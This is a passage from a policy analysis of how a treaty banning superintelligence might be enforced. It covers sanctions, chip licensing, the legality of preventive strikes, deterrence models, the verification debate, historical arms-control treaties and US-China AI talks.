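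Automatic penalties leave less room for judgment when the evidence is weak or the violation is an accident. Snapback had old sanctions on Iran to restore, but a new treaty would need a list of penalties that the United States and China both accepted at signing, before either knew which would be accused. Even then, countries may refuse to apply the penalties, as Russia and China did with those on Iran. Ford writes in the Fletcher Forum that the failure to deter withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not been due to a lack of ideas.

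Penalties could instead rise with the offense. A late chip register might bring extra inspectors, a refused inspection might require the owner to switch off the site's chips, and a country that carried out a forbidden training run might lose its hardware. The draft lists such penalties but doesn't match them to offenses. A scale like this gives governments, which are always tempted to do nothing, a response short of bombing. NIPP (2018), an American defense think tank, set out to study past responses to violations, and its list begins with inaction and accommodation. A rich violator may also accept small penalties and carry on. In November 2002, the IAEA's chief called for "zero tolerance" of nuclear violations. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* quotes him in arguing that the agency must report violators to the Security Council without delay. With AI, each step up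 the scale takes time, which the defector can use to finish building its system.

Scher and colleagues mention three ways to disable or confiscate chips without an attack. The United States and China could build switches into their large clusters so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. They could make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a license. Or they could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the treaty.

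A shutdown switch would act faster than any sanction, but a cheat could also use it to disable its rival's chips just before starting its own run. Hackers or a false alarm could cause the same damage. Licenses are safer because chips stop when they expire, without anyone sending a command, but they have to be short. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days, so a defector that had just renewed a 30-day license could finish. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 would need a new license every day or two, and a fault in the licensing system could then stop legal AI services around the world. Licenses wouldn't affect chips made before the treaty, and a government might learn to bypass the lock. Putting chips in a third country avoids these technical problems, but only works if the host can resist pressure, or an invasion, from the chips' owner.

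Members could also receive benefits that they would lose by cheating, such as access to AI services, monitored data centers or protection by stronger members. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar by restricting sales of certain industrial chemicals to countries outside it. Benefits make joining attractive and can be withdrawn without force. But providing them costs money, and a violator that has lost them has less reason to return to the treaty. The threat of losing them would also do little to deter the United States and China, which would supply most of them, or any leader who expected a superintelligence to be worth more.

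### Is a preventive strike legal?

The draft bases its case for Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter otherwise generally forbids states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorizes it.

Many lawyers accept that a state may strike just before an attack reaches it. The traditional test comes from an American protest after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster argued that the need for self-defense had to be immediate and overwhelming, leaving no time for deliberation. Using force against a threat that may develop later is harder to justify. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In 2004, a panel advising the UN secretary-general accepted force against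 an imminent attack but said that states worried about more distant threats should take their evidence to the Council.

The draft lets a member strike when another country is about to begin forbidden AI work, even if no attack is imminent. Because the draft presumes the worst of any unauthorized run above its limit, even secretly training a drug-discovery model could justify a strike, though on the usual reading of Article 51 that isn't an armed attack.

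Defenders can reply that the traditional test assumes a threatened country will get a later chance to defend itself. If a superintelligence could defeat every defense, the last chance would come before anyone finished building it, and waiting for an attack would make the right of self-defense worthless. The argument is serious, but governments can describe almost any feared weapon in the same way. In 2002 the United States argued that it couldn't wait for an imminent threat before acting against hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and the following year it invaded Iraq over weapons that didn't exist.

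Members would have agreed to the treaty's rules, which helps the legal case for enforcing them. A state may consent to foreign military action on its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts after the government changes its mind. The UN Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, and no treaty can take away the rights of a country that didn't sign it. The notes to the sister draft on *If Anyone Builds It* describe its writers as "not well-versed in international law". Security Council authorization would settle most of the legal objections, but any permanent member could veto it.

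### Could enforcement start a nuclear war?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Article XII makes no exception for nuclear-armed targets. A strike meant only to destroy chips might look like the start of a larger attack, especially if it began with cyberattacks on military networks. Data centers also employ civilians and support hospitals, banks and power companies. The draft tells attackers to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives them a lot of discretion.

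Scher and colleagues reply that force should come only after diplomacy has failed, hit a narrow target and stop once the threat is gone. They argue that force must remain an option because some leaders will wrongly think a superintelligence would benefit them, and nothing milder will deter them. They also consider a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war, so they think refusing to act carries a comparable risk.

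Some invented numbers show where the two sides part. The amount by which a strike reduces the risk of extinction is roughly:

g × s × c × k

Here g is the chance that the site houses a forbidden project, s is the chance that the project would produce a superintelligence if left alone, c is the chance that the superintelligence would cause extinction, and k is the chance that the strike would stop the project. Suppose s and k are both 50%. The table uses two values for g, 27%, the earlier figure for a site flagged from a distance, and 97%, the figure after inspectors had also reported forbidden work there.

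| Chance that a superintelligence causes extinction | Reduction in risk if g is 27% | Reduction in risk if g is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 6% | 22% |

If bombing a nuclear power had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, someone who put the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 10% would usually consider the strike reckless. They might still favor it if they had the strongest evidence of a violation, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who put the risk at 90% and had the same evidence would consider it reckless not to strike. Both would want an inspection first, but the United States or China could veto one.

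The formula also assumes that stopping one project ends the danger. If the defector or another country could try again within a few years, the strike would only delay the danger, at the same risk of war. The government under attack would also probably use a much lower value for c, or it wouldn't be building a superintelligence. It would decide how to respond in the belief that a foreign power was bombing its territory over a danger it didn't believe in.

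## When would the threat of punishment deter a government from cheating?

A government that is thinking of cheating has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if others stopped it. The simplest model of that choice has four quantities:

- d is the chance that others detect the violation while they can still stop it.
- r is the chance that they then act, and that the action works.
- G is what the government gains if nobody stops it.
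- C is what it loses if somebody does.

Give compliance a value of zero. Others stop the cheat with probability d × r, so cheating is worth (1 − dr)G − drC on average. The threat deters a government when that figure is negative, which means:

C/G > (1 − dr)/(dr)

If a treaty has good sensors (d = 0.9) but hesitant members (r = 0.3), it stops cheating 27% of the time, so the penalty must be at least 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 times the gain, to deter a government. With mediocre sensors (d = 0.5) but firm members (r = 0.9), it stops cheating 45% of the time, and the penalty needs to be only about 1.2 times the gain.

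Resolve looks more important than detection with those numbers, but other numbers would reverse the result. If the sensors are poor and d is only 0.2, even firm members need a penalty 4.6 times the gain to deter cheating. The table shows how much perfecting either factor alone would help.

| d | r | Cost needed, as a multiple of the gain | With perfect detection | With a certain response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
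| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

Raising the factor that is already high adds very little deterrence. Syria's chemical attacks resembled the top row, because investigators had good evidence but Russia blocked the penalties. A small, careful AI project would be closer to the bottom row. If others had a 1% chance of finding it each month for eight months, d would be about 0.08. Even with r at 0.9, the penalty would then have to be about 13 times the gain to deter cheating.

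Deterrence depends on the government's own estimate of each quantity. A government that wrongly thinks its rivals can't detect cheating will cheat, so a secret detection method catches violators without deterring them. Revealing the method would deter more governments but also help them evade it.

The loss C is hard to raise. As Iklé saw, a government that cheats and loses only its illegal project is hardly worse off than if it had complied. C is then close to zero, and the government can expect to gain by cheating unless the others are certain to stop it. To deter cheating, a penalty has to take away something the country would otherwise have kept, such as its trade or its legal data centers. If the gain is lasting dominance over every rival, it is hard to think of a penalty short of war that is several times as large.

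### Restraint between two rivals

The four-letter model describes one government making one decision, while two models published by RAND describe a pair of rivals watching each other over time. Both RAND models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a lower bar than superintelligence. RAND defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

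In the earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls from 50% to x. Acceleration by either one also imposes an expected cost S on both, for the risk of catastrophe. When its rival is holding back, a country gains by accelerating if:

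(0.5 − x)(A − B) > S

Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The expected gain from accelerating is then 20. If S is below 20, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If S is above 20, each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. It will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because it would then face the catastrophe risk anyway and might as well try to win.

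If countries choose each year whether to hold back or accelerate, a country that catches its rival accelerating can punish it by accelerating too. But this is only possible until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the countries can expect 19 more years of the benefits of restraint, and a country that cheats risks losing them all. At 50% a year, they can expect only one more year, so the punishment is 19 times smaller, while the chance that this year's cheating decides the race is ten times larger.

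RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, adds the possibility of secret cheating. In the first stage of its model, each country chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy already requires. In the second, the two countries repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. Neither can directly observe what the other is doing.

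Domestic oversight comes first because it provides the evidence of compliance. If Washington has no register of its companies' chips, it can't prove to Beijing that none of them are running a forbidden project, even when that is true. Each country also has less reason to open up its industry if it doubts that the other will, so two countries that would both prefer restraint can remain secretive. Sytsma and Moon find that the outcome depends on whichever country finds transparency more burdensome. They therefore suggest that a country consider helping its rival build the means of oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring. This is good advice, but it would be very hard to win political support for it in either country.

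They also find that fear of catastrophe deters only some cheating. A government that expects a disaster to harm it too has a reason not to cause one. But it might still hide a reserve of chips, or secretly train a model it considers safe, if it believes this would improve its position in the race without adding much danger. Only the prospect of detection deters that kind of cheating.

As AGI comes to seem close, detection also loses its deterrent effect because, as in the earlier model, little time remains to punish anyone. Sytsma and Moon conclude that the only threats that may still work then are ones that tie a country's position after AGI to its conduct before. One could imagine an agreement to share AGI's benefits only with countries that had complied. Sytsma and Moon want governments to set up such arrangements early, while ordinary punishment can still back them. However, a government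 that cheated and won by a wide margin wouldn't need a share. The idea would work better against a government that expected a close finish, or feared that it might cheat and still lose.

These results apply imperfectly to a superintelligence ban. In the 2025 model, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and its chance of arriving is the same in every round whatever the countries do, so the rivals choose only how fast to approach it. An effective ban would make arrival unlikely in any given year and give both countries a long future to protect. That should make restraint easier to sustain than in the model, until someone suspects a secret project.

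A pause can also lose its power to deter cheating while every country complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, so the leader has up to a year to respond to a secret advance. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the same advance would take less than six months. Deterring a faster advance takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth having from the start.

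The MIRI draft would let the United States and China cap chip production, which would slow this clock, but better algorithms would speed it up again.

### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Rivals might deter each other even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect states to disable such a project before it succeeds, perhaps first by covertly sabotaging its training runs and, if that fails, by destroying its equipment. A government that foresees this has less reason to start such a project.

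They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it can do harm, so it can work even if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage. In the model above, MAIM should raise r, because one country can act without a vote. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft would make much the same threat part of a treaty.

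Critics at RAND, led by political scientist Iskander Rehman, pointed out that a country loses its program whether it halts voluntarily or a rival wrecks it, so C is close to zero and the threat may deter nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM is useful even against a government that races regardless, because a string of escalating attacks would steer it towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection and expose its intentions. Most of these benefits come from slowing a rival down rather than deterring it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race, but they also find it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently.

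Another dispute is over what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, objected that this might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that a red line needn't be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas companies are likely to automate their research gradually, and a rival's spies would have to judge from outside when humans no longer played an important part.

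Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can see little of each other's progress, and that a sudden jump could catch them by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say it makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but poor visibility still weakens the threat. A government that doubts its rival can see its project will discount the danger of sabotage, and a rival that can't see the project may attack the wrong target.

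Critics also doubt that either side could carry out the threat, or survive doing so. Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither country has the means short of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to damage because the data centers are huge and hot, most laboratories have lax security and the supply chain is fragile. They say protecting all of this would take a developer a lot of time and effort and make it much less competitive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a developer did manage it, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which they call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the threat with American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

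People in this debate are sometimes arguing about different questions. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that rivals will threaten and sabotage each other's projects from the recommendation to bring that situation about, since someone can expect it and still dread it. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably agree that threats alone aren't enough, since they want agreed escalation steps, transparency and eventually verification. They see deterrence as a route to a treaty because they think wary rivals won't accept a halt that nobody can enforce.

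RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough to cope with the arrival of AGI, instead of restricting progress or relying entirely on coming first. In a September podcast, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller blamed much of the danger on the belief that one country will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some threshold. Their strategy would lower G, because if a country can survive losing the race, winning is worth less, and so is cheating. This makes sense for a rival's powerful but controllable AI, but the strategy offers much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

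### How beliefs change the payoffs

Two governments facing the same inspectors and penalties could make opposite choices if they expect different outcomes from superintelligence. Even weak enforcement should deter a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, because it would gain almost nothing by building one. A government that expects to rule the world with it sees an enormous gain and might still cheat.

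*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a way to put numbers on this. An agreement that holds is worth 1 to each side and a catastrophe is worth 0. Winning is worth U. The first to cheat starts a race, which it wins with probability w if there is no catastrophe. Fast detection keeps w near 50%, while slow detection gives the cheat a head start. If losing the race is also worth 0, a government does better by complying when it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above:

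1 − 1/(wU)

| Value of winning (U) | Risk needed if detection is fast (w = 50%) | Risk needed if detection is slow (w = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any risk at all | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% |
| 10 | 80% | 89% |

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can. A government that shared his view would comply in three of the six cases. When winning is worth three times as much as the treaty, it would comply with fast detection but not with slow detection. Monitoring therefore makes the most difference to governments with less extreme views. It changes nothing for a government already terrified of a takeover, and little for one that thinks winning is worth almost any risk.

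These thresholds are probably too high, because the calculation treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning, and assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their model has four possible outcomes. When both governments fear catastrophe enough, both pause and neither wants to cheat. When neither fears it much, both race, especially if they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, both may prefer a joint pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind uses the opportunity to race.

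Inspectors could help most where distrust is the only obstacle, but deterring a lagging country that wants to race also requires a penalty. The preprint also finds that a joint pause becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks, and when governments are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. Anyone who believes that "Whoever wins AI, wins", as President Trump said in remarks quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, is assuming that this advantage is as large as possible. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

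Fear of a shared catastrophe is still a weaker deterrent than fear of nuclear retaliation. In a nuclear standoff, a country can expect to survive if it doesn't attack and to face a devastating reply if it does. If the chance of that reply is 90%, then by the inequality at the start, the harm from nuclear war need only be a ninth of what the attacker hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that neither condition holds in an AGI race, because the loser would be too weak to strike back and a country that holds back still suffers if its rival loses control. A frightened government that is sure its rival is cheating may therefore race anyway.

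Fear of superintelligence raises r as well as lowering G, because a government convinced that a foreign project could kill its people has a strong reason to stop it. Deterrence is weakest when governments disagree about the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence will be a controllable tool expects to gain a lot by cheating, and may also assume that its alarmed neighbors are bluffing. Persuading it of the danger would deter it more than a somewhat larger penalty would.

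### The numbers nobody has

Nobody has measured d, r, G or C for a superintelligence treaty. Researchers have only rough estimates of the chance of finding a hidden project, and no great power has faced the kind of response the MIRI draft describes. Gan writes that the model's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Roussel and colleagues took their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, but the model depends on the beliefs of presidents and party leaders, who have reasons to hide them. Nobody knows how much acceleration improves a country's chances, how large a lead would be decisive, or whether a country with superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival.

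Games and tests could narrow some of these gaps. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND has started playing to explore when rivals would attack each other's AI projects. Players risk nothing by ordering a strike, so the game is better for suggesting what might push leaders towards one than for estimating how likely one is. Detection is easier to test, because one team can hide forbidden work while another looks for it. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley recommends tests with methods agreed beforehand, disclosed funding and independent replication.

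Even with a precise figure for d, governments would still have to decide whether it was high enough. Daley recalls that in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which inspectors would have been needed to check.

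## Is the missing piece political will or technology?

The argument over three inspections or seven can look like a technical problem that politicians failed to solve, or like a political dispute over a number. People who study a superintelligence treaty are divided in a similar way. Some think governments could enforce one with today's tools if they had the political will. Others think no amount of political will would be enough, because AI is too easy to hide. A third view is that political will and technology can't be separated, since better inspections would make governments more willing to support a treaty.

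Political will here covers willingness to join a treaty, to let inspectors in and to act against a violator. A government can be willing to do one but not the others. Assad's Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty but lied to the treaty's inspectors. The Security Council could agree to investigate Syria but not to punish it.

### The case that only will is missing

Scher and colleagues think the MIRI draft would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They say the political will doesn't exist yet.

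Their best argument is that strict rules need less technology. Inspectors need clever equipment to tell whether a working data center is training a model or running one, but they can easily tell whether it is switched off. Two frightened governments could shut down their largest clusters, count the chips and post guards at each other's data centers. People would then lose most of the AI services that the draft tries to preserve, and much of the verification research aims to prevent that loss.

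History offers some support for the view that the missing piece is political will. For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders treated foreign inspectors as spies. Then Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections on Soviet soil, and from 1988 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what came out of it. This change came from a new leader rather than new monitoring technology. The shortage of AI monitoring tools may also reflect weak political will, since so few people are working on them and either government could easily afford the test equipment.

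But switching off the declared data centers wouldn't reveal the undeclared ones. The claim that political will is the missing piece is also hard to disprove, because if a treaty collapsed, someone could always say that governments hadn't wanted it enough.

### The case that no treaty could work

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that a comprehensive treaty is futile for three reasons: verification, self-interest and the benefits of AI. Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, first compares AI with other weapons. A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants. A biological programme is easier to hide, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a government may reveal its programme by vaccinating its own people against a rare disease. He thinks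 AI leaves no such trace, because the methods are public, anyone can buy the chips, and a developer needs only a "credit card and a cloud account" and can copy a model in seconds.

Koonin's claim is true of small models but overstated for the largest training runs a treaty would ban, which need thousands of chips and megawatts of power. His claim is stronger for the future, because as algorithms improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips and comes closer to the bedroom laboratory he describes.

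His other two reasons concern political will more than technology. He argues that governments keep agreements as long as complying demands little of them, and cites the gap between what countries promised on greenhouse gases and what they did. Cheating on an AI treaty would be more tempting because AI also brings military power. Open societies would have to comply visibly, while closed ones could choose whether to comply.

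The benefits of AI make restraint harder to sustain at home. Most countries agreed to give up a weapon under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but under an AI treaty they would give up better cancer tests and crop yields, so doctors and farmers would join the companies in opposing it. The MIRI draft partly answers this objection by allowing existing AI and exempting some narrow uses, but countries would still lose whatever benefits more capable general systems might have brought. Koonin would accept agreements on narrower dangers, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks on nuclear command systems. He also notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, wants a rapid move to an American-Chinese détente built on AI arms control.

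*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law makes the United States comply, and because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down. The paper also argues that inspection is impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. That is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but it doesn't apply to a limit on training.

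Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to exploit its control of chips and chipmaking tools, which they say could last five to ten years. Koonin says AI lacks the physical chokepoints that earlier arms control relied on, but if Dodge and Hochberg are right that it has some, a treaty could use them too. Dodge and Hochberg say that the AI model Claude largely wrote their section on the state of AI, which was then edited. That section contains the five-to-ten-year estimate and the claim about inspection. Their main historical example suggests that the missing piece is political will. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and Dodge and Hochberg blame a lack of will to enforce it.

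Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, are less absolute. Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that nobody today has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. He also called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to approve it, which is an objection about political will. But the brothers expect a disaster to force a deal between the American and Chinese presidents, and they want the United States to have enforcement tools ready by then. They discuss one such tool, tamper-proof chips, with Faggella in *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*.

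### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, seismometers could not always distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and sometimes only an on-site inspection could settle the question. The United States had come down from asking for about twenty inspections a year to seven, while Khrushchev offered three.

Suppose instruments flagged 20 doubtful tremors a year and five of them were bombs. Three visits to tremors chosen at random would catch at least one bomb 60% of the time, and seven visits would do so 92% of the time. If only one of the 20 was a bomb, the chances would be 15% and 35%. These invented figures show why the number of visits mattered. Experts could calculate the odds, but seismology couldn't settle how many visits were enough, because that depended on how much a government feared a missed test.

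A deal was possible only if Moscow would allow at least as many inspection visits as the minimum Washington would accept. Better seismometers would have lowered the American minimum, and less fear of spying would have raised the Soviet maximum. Either change could have closed the gap, so it makes little sense to ask whether technology or will was to blame.

Daley recounts how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. An inspector who sees enough to judge whether a rival is complying may also see where the rival is vulnerable. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough to check compliance and permitted work shares a building with forbidden work. In other work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with fermenters. A silo is separate from civilian life and easy to recognize from above, while a fermenter may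 hold beer, a vaccine or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

An AI data center falls somewhere between the two. It is big and uses a lot of power, but the same site may be used for online shopping, scientific research and intelligence work. Inspectors checking a training run might ask for records of the chips, the network and how heavily they were used. From these records, they could also learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work.

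Daley argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose engineers write software that can recognize a forbidden run from a few power readings. The same software might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips break down, and a future AI might extract even more from the stored readings. The host therefore hands over less data, which leaves the other government with more doubt. Opponents of the treaty in that government's country use the doubt to demand stricter inspections, and the host becomes more afraid. To use the numbers from 1963, a better instrument might cut the visits one side needs from seven to five, but also cut the visits the other side will allow from three to one, leaving them still four apart.

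Daley's remedy is equipment that reveals little beyond whether a country is complying, with a way for the host to check what information leaves the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Daley's example is also milder than a ban, since the two countries in it keep developing AI but agree to declare and monitor large training runs. He concedes that a leading country that expected its advantage to be decisive would have no reason to join.

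Governments also choose how much doubt to accept. Exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity muffles the tremor, by a factor of about seventy in an American experiment in 1966. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how politicians who opposed a test ban assumed that hiding a test this way would be easy and called any chance of it disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a country risked if caught. An AI treaty would raise similar disputes over how small a hidden training run inspectors had to be able to find.

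A rough calculation shows how much will better verification can replace. Let V be what a government gains from a treaty that holds, compared with racing. Let L be what it loses, also compared with racing, if a rival cheats and gets away with it, and let q be the chance of that. Joining is worthwhile when:

V/L > q/(1 − q)

If q is 30%, the treaty has to be worth at least 43% of the possible loss, L. If better monitoring cuts q to 10%, the treaty has to be worth only 11% of L, so a government that values it about a quarter as much would still join. But a government that expects that a successful cheater would rule it forever will set L so high that no realistic monitoring is good enough.

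### Three treaties where will and verification came apart

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has excellent monitoring but isn't in force. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind its verification system, mostly before governments began negotiating the text. Most of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories now operate, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty can't take effect without ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts about verification. The network has improved a great deal since then, but the Senate hasn't voted on the treaty again.

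Weak commitment has in turn damaged verification. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, so nobody can use them to settle an accusation. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) reports that President Trump accused China of secretly testing in 2020, which China denied, and threatened to resume American tests. Yet no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Governments seem able to keep to a limit they won't formally accept, at least while they see little need to break it.

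New START, signed in 2010, shows that working verification can't by itself keep a treaty in force. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them return in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The two governments still had ways to count missiles, but they no longer trusted each other enough to continue. In *No Losers*, Perkovich blames the wider decline of nuclear arms control on domestic politics that punish compromise, as well as on new technologies and contests among more than two powers.

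Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 without any system of inspection, and many agreed to this readily because they thought germs made poor weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

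Later attempts to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Fermenters are hard to inspect for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but Daley also points to disputes over business secrets, biodefense and export controls.

The test ban and New START support the view that political will matters most. The Biological Weapons Convention shows a risk in that view, because its members were willing to sign but one of the most important was not willing to comply, and nobody could check. A quick ban on superintelligence that left verification for later could fail in the same way. Three treaties are too few to prove a rule. None of them limited something that two rivals both expected to decide their future, so an AI treaty may be harder than these examples suggest.

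### Are Washington and Beijing willing to join?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *MAD problem* quotes people familiar with the talks as saying that the Americans sent senior security officials and technical experts, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. This doesn't look like the government Dodge and Hochberg suppose, one eager to sign a treaty and cheat on it. China does promote international AI bodies in which it would have a large say, but Tong Zhao, an arms control expert cited in the same article, says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically more advanced country.

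In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks after a two-year gap (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* attributes much of this to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws that spring. The two governments discussed AI in September during trade talks in the United States. A Chinese official quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) called this their first dialogue under the May agreement.

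At a summit in Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so this dialogue is not a negotiation about superintelligence in the treaty's sense.

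Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks would prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit what anyone may build. Trump told NBC after the summit that he and Xi both favored at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27, the Taiwanese United Daily News reported, but it is unclear whether it took place.

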